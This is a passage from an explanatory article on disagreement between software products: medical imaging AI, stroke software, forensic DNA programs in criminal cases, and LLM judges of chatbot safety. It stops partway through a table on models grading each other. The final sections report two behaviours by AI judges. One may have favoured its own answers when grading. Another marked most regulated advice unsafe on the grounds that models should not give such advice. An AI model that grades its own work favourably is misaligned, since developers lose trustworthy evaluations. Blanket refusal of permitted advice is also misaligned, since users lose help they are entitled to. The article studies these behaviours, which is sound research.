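The programs disagreed on 50 examinations for consolidation (18%) and on 38 for effusion (14%). In most of these splits only Rayvolve raised a flag, as different thresholds would produce. The researchers may have contributed to the splits by counting every grade above "no" as a flag. Rayvolve grades a finding as "no", "low" or "high", and ChestView grades it as "no", "doubt" or "yes". If Rayvolve gives a "low" more readily than ChestView gives a "doubt", many of the splits would disappear under a stricter definition. That would not explain the 7 consolidation splits and 4 effusion splits in which only ChestView raised a flag.

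Pneumothorax was on ChestView's list but not on Rayvolve's. If the man with chest pain had come to this hospital, only ChestView could have flagged a collapsed lung. If it had, a doctor who took the lack of a flag from Rayvolve as a negative result would have wrongly thought the two products disagreed.

Bosbach and colleagues compared two programs, Rayvolve and ChestView, with radiologists' reports, without an independent check on the diagnoses. For consolidation, Rayvolve differed from the report on 77 examinations and ChestView on 67. The programs differed from each other on only 50, so both must have differed from the report on 47. Among the 50 examinations where the programs disagreed, the report matched ChestView on 30 and Rayvolve on 20. Always following ChestView, which had the better record, would therefore have given the radiologist's answer in only 60% of these disagreements. The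 47 cases where both programs differed from the report could be shared errors, mistakes by radiologists or different ideas of what counts as consolidation. The radiologists could see both programs' results while writing their reports, which may have raised the agreement.

The programs disagreed about consolidation more often when patients were not standing (27% of examinations) than when they were (15%). Position may not be the only cause, because each standing patient also had a second image, taken from the side, which gave the programs more information.

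How much products differ also depends on the task. In *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2024) tested seven lung-nodule programs on images from Dutch hospitals. Four did better than human readers, and there was no evidence that the other three differed from the readers. The same study tested two programs that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Their root-mean-square errors were 0.63 and 0.57 years, so the gap between the two programs, measured the same way, can't exceed the sum of 1.2 years. Similarly, two yes-or-no programs can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates.

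### Different measurements, same treatment

Whether a gap of that size matters depends on what a doctor would do with each answer. The clearest example comes from stroke. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can sometimes remove it using a tube threaded through the blood vessels, a procedure called thrombectomy. To help select patients, software uses a CT scan of blood flow to estimate the volume of tissue that is probably beyond rescue (the core) and the volume at risk that may recover (the penumbra).

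Carey's *AI stroke software differences don't affect thrombectomy eligibility* describes how Benjamin Alwood and colleagues compared two commercial programs, Viz.ai and Rapid AI, on 362 stroke cases. Viz.ai's volume estimates were on average 8 millilitres larger for the core and 18 millilitres larger for the penumbra. But the share of patients who qualified for thrombectomy under the criteria of the major DEFUSE-3 trial did not differ significantly between the programs.

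Both results can be true because the decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a patient qualifies only if the core is smaller than 70 millilitres. If one program estimates 20 millilitres and the other 28, the patient qualifies either way. A difference of 8 millilitres changes the decision only for patients near the limit.

The one exception was a single model of scanner at one hospital, where eligibility was 7% higher with Viz.ai. Scanners of that model at two hospitals also caused most of the difference in volumes. Alwood and colleagues recommend that hospitals work out the best scan settings with the software vendor and the scanner's maker, which might prevent some disagreements.

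The programs could find equal shares of patients eligible without choosing the same patients. If 20 patients qualified only with Viz.ai and another 20 only with Rapid AI, the totals would match, but 40 people's treatment would depend on the choice of software. A hospital therefore has to compare the results patient by patient. In one such comparison of two MRI programs, JLK PWI and RAPID, kappa for eligibility under the DEFUSE-3 criteria was 0.76, far above the 0.24 for the Sheffield programs.

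The review *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* is more cautious, warning that the programs' volume estimates are not interchangeable and that treatment decisions could diverge in extreme cases. The important trials used RapidAI to select patients, so the usual volume limits suit that program's measurements. A hospital with different software should test those limits on its own patients before adopting them. McHugh (2026), in *One scan, two answers*, observes that doctors often apply the limits as if the programs were interchangeable.

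Hospitals should therefore measure how often the programs' outputs would lead to different decisions. They can run both programs on past patients, work out what action each output would lead to, and count the patients whose treatment would change in each direction. On a chest X-ray, "tumour" and "collapse" would count as agreement if both led to a CT scan. Disagreement can still be large when measured this way, as with the Sheffield programs, which would have sent very different numbers of people for CT.

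### Five networks that check one product

A hospital can also use disagreement to decide how far to trust a product it already has. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) developed an Ensembled Monitoring Model at Stanford to do this, and tested it on a commercial, FDA-cleared program that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The method uses only the program's verdict, because the hospital can't see its training data or internal calculations.

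The researchers trained five networks of different designs on 18,370 scans from a public competition to detect the same kind of bleeding. Every new scan goes to the commercial program and all five networks. Each network answers yes or no, and confidence in the commercial program's answer depends on how many of them match it.

| Commercial verdict | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
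|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 networks agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 networks agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

The researchers chose these cut-offs with advice from radiologists, after checking how accurate the program was at each level of agreement. "Similar" means that the radiologist should trust the verdict about as much as she would have without the networks. When confidence falls, she may set the verdict aside and read the scan in the usual way. The networks' results never replace the commercial verdict, so the hospital doesn't need a rule for breaking ties. However, the cut-offs allow a lot of disagreement with negative verdicts. If the program finds no bleed but four of the five networks find one, confidence stays the same.

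Fang and colleagues tested the method on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a bleed. The preprint's counts give these error rates:

| Commercial verdict | Networks | Scans | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All five agree | 653 | 21 (3%) |
| Bleed | At least one disagrees | 190 | 39 (21%) |
| No bleed | All five agree | 964 | 117 (12%) |
| No bleed | At least one disagrees | 1,112 | 415 (37%) |

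At least one of the five networks disagreed with the program on 454 of its 592 errors, or 77%. All five agreed with the program on the other 138, including 117 bleeds that they all missed. Most of the 138 scans showed either very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled it, such as a calcium deposit. The researchers warn that complete agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence. They also don't know whether the commercial program was trained on the same competition scans as their networks, which could have led to shared errors.

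Bleeds are far less common in many hospital departments than in this test set, so the researchers resampled the scans so that 30%, 15% or 5% showed a bleed. They assumed that a radiologist would correct every error among the scans with decreased confidence, and calculated how much accuracy would rise relative to the program alone. They compared this gain with the rate of false alarms, meaning warnings about correct verdicts.

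| Scans with a bleed | "Bleed" verdicts: gain | "Bleed" verdicts: false alarms | "No bleed" verdicts: gain | "No bleed" verdicts: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

For positive verdicts, the gain grew as bleeds became rarer, because more of the program's flags were false and the networks could catch them. For negative verdicts, the benefit almost vanished when 15% of scans showed a bleed, and at 5%, false alarms were more than three times the gain. The program was already right about 98% of its negative verdicts at that level, so there was little to correct. A rate near 5% is realistic, since 6.5% of scans from emergency units in the hospital's own records showed a bleed.

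The comparison treats an unnecessary review and a corrected error as equally important. At 5%, based on the figures, there would be three or four unnecessary reviews for each missed bleed that a radiologist would catch. A hospital might well accept that, since a second look takes a few minutes and a missed bleed can kill. Whether the warnings are worthwhile depends on how much each outcome matters as well as on how common bleeds are.

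The assumption that radiologists correct every error they are warned about is optimistic. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI program for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the program's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the program or become less willing to contradict it. Radiologists also differed widely, and some rejected half of the positive results. The same warning could therefore lead to different outcomes depending on who receives it and when.

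Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that the monitoring model performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups. They suggest that regulators consider requiring vendors to provide such monitoring, since many hospitals lack the labelled scans or computing power to build their own.

### Who settles a split?

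Some hospitals already run two products on the same patients. Three of the four stroke centres in Alwood's study used Viz.ai and Rapid AI at the same time, but Carey's article mentions no rule for a patient who qualified with only one of them. In the Swiss hospital, both programs saved their results to the image archive. The radiologist could consult them but remained responsible for the report. A search found no hospital or screening programme with a written procedure for disagreements between two AI products, although some may have unpublished rules.

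Breast screening comes closest, because it has long had a procedure for disagreements between people. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes standard double reading, in which two readers each decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration for a final decision.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested replacing one of the two human readers with AI, using the records of 50,000 women from two centres in Britain's National Health Service. Twenty-two readers handled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. After arbitration, a human paired with AI was no worse than two humans, within a margin of 5%, in both sensitivity and specificity. The arbitrators corrected many of the program's unnecessary recalls. But they also overruled it on some women whose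 cancers were found later, between screening rounds or at the next one. The program may have detected something that the arbitrators couldn't see or didn't believe, and the researchers suggest that better explanations from the program could help.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. A case went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist found it suspicious or if the program gave it the highest risk score, 10. The program could therefore send a case to the meeting but could not keep one out. The radiologists saw its result only at the meeting.

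A hospital could adapt either procedure to two AI products, but it would need to know how many cases to expect. If the Swiss hospital had used an arbitrator whenever the programs disagreed about consolidation or effusion, the arbitrator would have reviewed between 50 and 88 of the 279 examinations (18% to 32%), depending on how often the programs disagreed about both. This range doesn't count findings that only one of the programs reports.

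## What happens when two forensic programs disagree about the same DNA?

In at least two American criminal cases, the two leading programs for interpreting DNA, STRmix and TrueAllele, have given very different results for the same sample. Forensic laboratories rarely learn which program was right, because nobody knows for certain whose DNA is in a sample from a crime. When two medical programs disagree about a patient, a later scan or biopsy often shows which one was right.

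Both programs are statistical models based on equations their makers wrote for how DNA produces a signal, whereas the X-ray programs use machine learning and were trained on labelled examples. But a court that receives two results is in much the same position as the doctor with programs A and B. Separate teams built the programs, laboratories tested both on samples from known people, and the jury can't redo the analysis itself.

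### How software weighs a DNA mixture

A forensic DNA profile covers about twenty places in the genome, called loci, where people often differ. At each locus a person has two alleles, or versions, one from each parent. A laboratory copies the DNA at these loci millions of times. An instrument then sorts the copies by length and draws a chart with a peak for each allele it detects. A peak's height, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu), reflects how much of that DNA there was.

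If two people touched the same object, the chart shows peaks from both but not which peak came from whom. Lemieux (2025) explains in *Findings and Conclusions of the Court*, a New Jersey ruling on STRmix, that an analyst can separate two people by eye if one left much more DNA than the other. The analyst usually can't do this if they left similar amounts or if three or more people contributed.

Small amounts of DNA make this harder. An allele may leave no visible peak (drop-out), a stray allele may appear (drop-in), and the copying process leaves small false peaks beside real ones (stutter). The instrument also produces background noise, so most laboratories set an analytical threshold and ignore every peak below it. *Encoding of low-quality DNA profiles as genotype probability matrices* (2016) gives the typical range as 25 to 50 relative fluorescence units (rfu).

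Probabilistic genotyping software calculates how well different combinations of people would explain the peaks. Suppose a sample contains DNA from two people. Under hypothesis H₁, they are the suspect and an unknown person, and under H₂ they are two unknown people. Let O be the peaks at one locus and S one possible combination of the two people's alleles. The likelihood ratio at that locus is

LR = Σ Pr(O | S) Pr(S | H₁) / Σ Pr(O | S) Pr(S | H₂)

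Each sum runs over all possible combinations. Pr(O | S) is the probability of seeing those peaks if the combination is correct, allowing for the amount of DNA each person left and for drop-out, drop-in and stutter. Pr(S | H) is the probability of the combination before anyone looks at the peaks. It depends on how common each allele is in the population and, under H₁, on the suspect's own alleles. The ratio for the whole sample is roughly the product of the ratios at all the loci. A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 supports the claim that he did not.

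There are far too many possible explanations of the peaks to test them all, so both programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method makes a small random change to one explanation, usually keeps the change if the new explanation fits better, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The choice of threshold can reverse the result. For simplicity, suppose only one person left DNA and the suspect has alleles 12 and 15. With a threshold of 40 rfu, the only visible peak is at 12. The suspect's 15 could have dropped out, and the software gives this pattern a probability of 25% if he left the DNA and 10% if someone else did, a ratio of 2.5. With a threshold of 25 rfu, a small peak also appears at 17. The suspect has no 17, so he could have left the DNA only if his 15 dropped out and the peak at 17 is stray. The software might give this pattern a probability of 0.3% if he left the DNA and 3% if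 someone else did, a ratio of 0.1. Lowering the threshold corrects a misleading result if the peak at 17 is real, but creates one if the peak is noise.

### Two results for one plastic bag

The best-documented disagreement comes from a federal drug case in California, in which the defendant asked for DNA tests on two packages of drugs. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes the results for one of them, a plastic bag with very little DNA on it. STRmix calculated that the peaks in the DNA data were 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed DNA than if he had. TrueAllele put the same ratio between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population's allele frequencies it used.

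Both results favoured the defendant, but they differed in how strongly, and that difference can decide a case. Suppose the other evidence had made it ten times more likely than not that he had left DNA on the bag. STRmix's result would reduce the probability to 29%, while TrueAllele's lowest figure would reduce it to about 1 in 120,000.

TrueAllele's lowest figure is 50,000 times STRmix's, but small differences at each locus can produce a gap this large because the ratios multiply across loci. If the programs differed by a factor of 1.7 at each of the 21 loci, their totals would differ by about that much.

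Thompson examined the results locus by locus. He attributes the gap to differences in modelling methods and settings, the analytical threshold, and the estimated share of DNA from each person. He also points to what he calls an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele uses to assign ratios at some loci. He concludes that such analyses rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions", and that laboratories need to test the programs on samples that come from known people and closely resemble the evidence. He argues that when two programs interpret the same evidence very differently, one or both may be untrustworthy.

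Thompson also criticizes how the analyst reported STRmix's result. The software produces a range of plausible ratios, and laboratories often report the lower end because this is cautious when the evidence points towards a suspect. But when the ratio is below 1, the lower end is the strongest evidence that the suspect did not contribute. This may explain why one reply to Thompson gives the reported ratio as 0.11, or 1 in 9, instead of 1 in 24.

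Thompson explains in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023) that he consulted for the prosecution in the case but neither testified nor wrote a report. The prosecution had asked the court to exclude the DNA evidence because it helped the defendant. The court held a hearing but never ruled. Thompson refers to a trial, but both replies to his article say there was none. According to TrueAllele's developer, the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and the court accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

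### Does a difference in inputs explain the gap?

Each of the two replies was co-written by a developer of one of the programs. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) defend TrueAllele in their commentary on Thompson's article. Perlin invented the program and runs Cybergenetics, the company that sells it. Butt works for a county medical examiner in Ohio and had published a validation of TrueAllele with Perlin. Wilson is at George Mason University.

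Perlin and colleagues argue that the programs gave different results because they received different data. TrueAllele models the background noise instead of relying on a laboratory's threshold, and it used 210 peaks, ten at each of the 21 loci. STRmix, with a threshold of 40 rfu, used 24 peaks at 14 loci. When they lowered STRmix's threshold to 10 rfu, its result became 1 in 4.8 million, close to TrueAllele's 1 in 1.2 million.

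Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, also attribute the gap mainly to the inputs. They count the original results as agreeing, because both supported excluding the defendant. When they reran STRmix at 25 rfu, it gave 1 in 125,000, compared with about 1 in 1.7 million from TrueAllele. One of the four, John Buckleton, helped develop STRmix and works for ESR, a New Zealand research institute that is one of the program's two developers. He and another of the four, Michael Coble, later testified for the prosecution in the New Jersey case in which Lemieux ruled.

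The table combines STRmix's results for the bag from both replies. The two groups used different settings, so the comparison is approximate.

| Threshold | Assumed contributors | STRmix ratio | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rfu | 2 | 1 in 3.35 | Perlin and colleagues |
| 40 rfu | 2 | 1 in 24 | Analyst in the case |
| 25 rfu | 2 | 1 in 125,000 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| 25 rfu | 3 | 1 in 20 | Kalafut and colleagues |
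| 20 rfu | 2 | 1 in 30.5 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| 10 rfu | 2 | 1 in 4.8 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| 10 rfu | 3 | 1 in 4 | Kalafut and colleagues |

STRmix's results for this one bag differ from each other by more than the original STRmix result differed from TrueAllele's. This supports the view that the inputs caused most of the gap. A hospital can remove a difference in inputs by rerunning two X-ray programs on the same image, but the court would still have had to decide which peaks to trust, because neither input was a mistake. The laboratory had validated its threshold of 40 rfu, and TrueAllele is designed to use fainter peaks.

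More data did not always strengthen the result. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 rfu increased the number of peaks STRmix used from 38 to 54, but weakened its result from 1 in 30.5 million to 1 in 4.8 million. Its close match with TrueAllele therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen for the comparison.

Kalafut and colleagues do not claim that their result at 25 rfu is better than the original. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 25 rfu added 11 peaks, four that matched the defendant's alleles and seven that did not. If the seven are real, they are good evidence that someone else left the DNA, but the likelihood ratio can't show whether they are real or noise. Laboratories usually set the threshold well above the noise because they consider it worse to accept a false peak than to lose a real one.

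The number of contributors matters just as much. At 25 rfu, assuming three people instead of two changed the ratio from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 20. An extra person can account for peaks that don't fit the suspect, which makes it harder to exclude him. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person, even at 10 rfu. When they ran a version of STRmix's calculation that allows for either two or three people, the ratio was about 1 in 17,000.

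Thompson had recommended reruns like these to test whether a result holds up. Kalafut and colleagues object that an analyst would have many ratios and no way of knowing which was best, and might be tempted to choose the one that suited a particular side. They point out that Thompson himself once compared some DNA analysts to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Thompson agrees that it is unethical to adjust a threshold to get a desired result, but he thinks the reruns would have been informative. A laboratory could reduce the temptation by reporting every rerun and by choosing which ones to do before seeing the suspect's profile. The jury would then have to make sense of a range of ratios, but it would know how much the result depended on the analyst's assumptions.

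### Can both results be right?

A likelihood ratio has no known correct value in a particular case, so experts can only check a program's ratios over many samples. Kalafut and colleagues would therefore judge the programs by their track records, as Goldman recommends for human experts.

Calibration is the equivalent of a track record for likelihood ratios. Suppose a laboratory tests a program on equal numbers of people who did and did not contribute to known samples. If the program is well calibrated, it will give a ratio of 1 in 24 to non-contributors 24 times as often as to contributors.

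Two programs can both pass this test and still give different ratios for the same bag because they use different information, as two well-calibrated medical models can give one patient different risks. STRmix's 1 in 24 could be a fair summary of the 24 peaks above its threshold, and TrueAllele's 1 in 1.2 million a fair summary of all 210. If both were well calibrated on samples this faint, the court would have good reason to prefer TrueAllele's result, because it uses more of the evidence. But it is much less clear that either program's calibration has been tested well enough on such samples to justify a number as large as TrueAllele's.

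A direct test would be very difficult. If the ratios are correct, a true contributor should get a ratio of 1 in 24 or lower in at most one sample out of 24, and a few hundred known samples could reveal a serious departure from that. But a true contributor should get 1 in 1.2 million or lower in at most one sample out of 1.2 million, and no laboratory can prepare enough samples to check this directly. Perlin and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1 in 222 million for TrueAllele's result, but this figure comes from the program's own calculated distribution of ratios, so it depends on the same model that is in dispute.

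### New York v. Hillary

In a New York murder case, the programs disagreed about whether there was any evidence against the defendant. In October 2011, someone strangled a 12-year-old boy in his home in Potsdam. Prosecutors later charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother and had briefly lived with the family.

According to the judge's *Decision & Order* (Catena, 2016), the State Police laboratory excluded Hillary from every DNA sample it could compare except scrapings from the fingernails of the boy's left hand, which contained too little information for the analysts to include or exclude him. In 2013 the laboratory turned to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program gave an inconclusive result. After Hillary's indictment in 2014, the prosecution sent the data to ESR, and Buckleton analysed it with STRmix.

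Catena's decision doesn't give STRmix's result, and other accounts conflict. *TrueAllele® and STRmix™*, a thesis from the University of California, Davis, reports that STRmix excluded Hillary. Kalafut and colleagues, including Buckleton, give a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 in favour of his having contributed. Cybergenetics, which helped the defence free of charge, writes in *TrueAllele v. Other Software* (2024) that STRmix included Hillary with a threshold of 50 rfu but excluded him with one of 30 rfu.

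STRmix probably did not simply exclude the suspect, because the decision shows that the prosecution wanted to use its result and the defence wanted to keep it out. If the threshold did reverse the result, that could explain why people remember the case differently. Perlin's TrueAllele results were also less neutral than "inconclusive" suggests. In a 2014 email quoted by Kalafut and colleagues, he wrote that most runs had counted against a match, and that any DNA from the suspect would make up only 1% to 5% of the sample.

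Catena accepted that forensic scientists generally regard STRmix as reliable, but he excluded its result because the State Police laboratory had never validated it. STRmix needs settings that describe how a laboratory's own equipment behaves, such as how often stray alleles appear (the drop-in rate) and how large stutter peaks are. ESR had validated the program only on data from its own laboratory, so Buckleton took settings from several other sources. For example, he set the drop-in rate to zero, although Catena noted that a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Buckleton told the court that validation in the laboratory was best practice and that he had done the "next best".

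The prosecution asked Catena to reconsider. He refused in a second *Decision & Order* that September, because nobody disputed that the laboratory had not validated STRmix. He acquitted Hillary later that month.

Catena asked whether anyone had shown that STRmix worked on data from this laboratory. Nobody had, so he did not have to decide which program was right. As with the X-ray programs, a program's validation applies only to the equipment and settings used in the test.

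### One program in two laboratories

A later case shows how much validated ranges can differ for the same program. In November 2018, emergency workers found a couple and their two children dead at a burning house in Colts Neck, New Jersey. Prosecutors charged a relative, Paul Caneiro, with murder. Bode Technology, a private laboratory, analysed evidence with STRmix version 2.5.11, and the New Jersey State Police later analysed two samples with version 2.8.0.

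The laboratories appear to have worked on different samples, so the case doesn't show whether the two versions would agree. Lemieux's ruling describes what each laboratory had tested and which samples it would accept.

| | Bode | New Jersey State Police |
|---|---|---|
| Most contributors accepted | 4 | 4 |
| Fewest loci with usable data | 3 for each contributor | 7 for the sample |
| Smallest amount from one person in the tests | 25 picograms | 6.25 picograms |
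| Smallest share from one person in the tests | About 5%, with one sample at 3% | 2% |
| Mixtures of relatives in the tests | Not studied directly | Included |

Bode could calculate a likelihood ratio for a sample with usable data at five loci, while the State Police would decline to analyse it. Defendants in the same state could therefore face different evidence depending on where the police sent the sample.

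The defence argued in Sellitti and Lerer's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) that some of Bode's samples lay outside or close to the limits of its validation. It said that only two of the laboratory's test samples had a contributor with both 25 picograms and 5% of the DNA. Lemieux replied that no sample in the case fell below both limits. This is a weak answer, because a sample below just one limit still differs from those in the validation. It would have been more convincing to compare each sample with the most similar ones Bode had tested and see how often STRmix had been right about those.

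The people in the case were also related to one another. Relatives share many alleles, so a ratio can support including a relative of the true contributor. Bode's ratios compared Caneiro only with an unknown, unrelated person. That comparison can overstate the evidence against him if the alternative source of the DNA is a relative. Lemieux accepted that this could make the ratios less informative but considered it a matter for cross-examination. On 6 March 2025 he admitted the results from both laboratories, finding that each had used STRmix reliably.

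### Faint and complex mixtures

The programs agree much more often on ordinary samples. The Davis thesis compared TrueAllele with two versions of STRmix on 36 mixtures of two to five people and found no statistically significant difference overall, although some individual results differed. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a recent review, reports that STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix usually gave ratios within a factor of ten of each other for mixtures.

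Faint and degraded samples cause more trouble. Cybergenetics describes a 2024 study in which Susan Greenspoon and colleagues at Virginia's forensic laboratory compared TrueAllele and STRmix. For one badly degraded item, STRmix supported including a person at a threshold of 75 rfu but excluding him at 10 rfu. TrueAllele and human analysts both favoured exclusion. Cybergenetics has an obvious interest in publicizing this example, but STRmix's results also depended heavily on faint peaks in the California case.

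Official reviewers have focused on the same weakness. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed several forensic methods. It found that published studies supported using some programs on mixtures of three people if the person who left the least DNA supplied at least 20% of it. It called for further testing by independent groups on more complex mixtures. Hillary's possible share of 1% to 5% was far below that level, although his case involved only two people.

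In a 2017 addendum, which Thompson quotes, PCAST advised judges to check whether published validations cover samples like the one in the case. That means comparing the amount and quality of the DNA, the number of contributors and the suspect's share. PCAST also wrote that Perlin had told its members his approach could not, mathematically, implicate the wrong person. Perlin and his employees deny that he said this, while Buckleton, who attended the meeting, supports PCAST's account. A mathematical proof can't replace tests on known samples, because it would show only that the conclusion follows from the model's assumptions.

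The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has since reviewed how laboratories interpret DNA mixtures. Its reviewers concluded in a 2021 draft that laboratories had not made enough data public for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods were, including the software, and encouraged laboratories to publish their validation data. The final review, in a passage Lemieux quotes, suggests that laboratories test a method on samples more complex than the one in the case. If the method performs well on samples with more contributors, less DNA or more degradation, there is good reason to trust it on an easier one.

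STRmix's supporters have answered part of this criticism with results from 31 laboratories, which tested the program on 2,825 mixtures. Dennis McNevin and three colleagues called the work a "valuable first step" and suggested further experiments, according to a *Response to* their commentary (2020). A large total helps less if only a few of the mixtures resemble the evidence in a particular case. The laboratories would need to report how often STRmix was wrong for each combination of amount of DNA, number of contributors and the suspect's share of the DNA.

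Courts have not settled how much testing is enough. New York's highest court, in an opinion by DiFiore (2022), upheld the use of TrueAllele, including its use of peaks so low that one of a person's two alleles may be missing. In 2025 a Minnesota court excluded testimony about what an analyst claimed was a five-person mixture (Forensic Resources, *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order (MN 2025)*). The same year a New York judge, Gopee, refused to hold a hearing on whether scientists accept STRmix for mixtures that may involve five or more people. Bode and the New Jersey State Police would not have analysed a five-person mixture.

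## What happens when automated judges disagree about an AI model?

A forensic laboratory can test its software on DNA from known people. An AI developer testing whether a chatbot's answers are safe has no equivalent samples, because safety is partly a matter of opinion. People can label the answers, but a large test produces far more than they have time to read, so developers have a second language model grade most of them.

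An automated judge is an AI model that evaluates another model's answers. It receives the user's question, the chatbot's answer and a rubric, which lists criteria such as whether the answer includes a warning. It then returns a verdict on each criterion. Some judges instead compare two answers and choose the better one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) explain in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that developers use the verdicts to score models and to reward them in training, and that researchers validate judges against human labels.

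In such a validation, several people label a sample of answers, and the majority's label usually counts as correct. If the judge matches the majority about as often as a single person does, it can reasonably stand in for one more person on answers like those in the sample. But if most people wrongly call an answer safe, there is no later test, like a CT scan in medicine, to reveal the mistake.

### Six judges and one rubric

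Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave the same answers to six judges from five companies. GPT-4o-mini had written the answers. It was responding to 300 requests for advice or decisions, many of them in regulated fields such as finance, and to 56 requests involving violence, crime or self-harm. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

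alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The scale reads the same way as kappa. The table gives the results for the English versions.

| Question | Regulated advice | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it refuse the request? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
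| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges' verdicts on the safety of regulated advice matched 74% of the time, yet alpha was slightly below zero. This can happen when one judge applies a different standard. Suppose five judges call every answer safe and a sixth calls every answer unsafe. Ten of the 15 pairs of judges always agree, so agreement is 67% and disagreement is 33%. But only one verdict in six is "unsafe", so assigning the same verdicts at random would produce disagreement 28% of the time. Alpha is −0.2 because the judges disagree more often than they would by chance.

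One of the six judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, did differ in this way. It marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The study asked for a one-line reason with every verdict, so it can identify differences in how judges read the rubric. A developer can remove this kind of disagreement by deciding whether the advice is acceptable at all and writing the decision into the rubric.

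Individual judges were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning. In the examples they read closely, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this judge was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. They had no human labels, so they couldn't determine which of the six judges was most accurate.

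### Running the same judge again

A judge's verdict can also change at random from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this with two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 tasks ranging from mathematics to ethics. For each task, the judges compared the same two answers of similar quality 50 times.

On average, about 86% of a judge's verdicts on a task matched its own most common verdict. The two judges' most common verdicts matched each other on 22 of the 29 tasks, or 76%. The first percentage compares single runs with a majority, while the second compares two majorities, in which much of the random variation has already cancelled out. More runs would therefore probably not have resolved most of the seven disagreements. In three cases GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner, which suggests that the judges had different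 thresholds for preferring one answer.

Results varied widely around the 86% average. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about a third of the tasks, but on one reasoning task GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in only 44% of the runs. Across all tasks, a judge had to be run 11 times for its majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs. Making the judges always choose their most probable words cut the share of dissenting verdicts from about 13% to 3% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 14% to 8% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 tests.

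Repeated runs can separate random variation from stable differences between judges, but they don't explain the stable differences. GPT-4o-mini preferred the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan attributes this mainly to a bias towards whichever answer comes first, but acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favoured its own work, since it had also written the A answers.

### When a model grades itself

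Afrasyab (2026) tested for this kind of favouritism in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. The study deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 medical conversations, so that important details might be missing. A safe answer would point out the gap, ask a question or express suitable uncertainty, while an unsafe one would be as confident as if nothing were missing. Four models from different companies answered all 50 conversations and then judged all 200 answers.

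The table shows the share of each model's answers that the judges marked unsafe, with the model's rank in brackets. The last column leaves out the judge from the model's own company.

| Model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | Three judges from other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% (1) | 6% (1) | 10% (1) | 8% (1) | 8% (1) |
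| GPT-5.5 | 14% (2) | 22% (2=) | 33% (3) | 36% (4) | 30% (3) |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% (3) | 22% (2=) | 26% (2) | 26% (2) | 21% (2) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% (4) | 28% (4) | 44% (4) | 28% (3) | 33% (4) |

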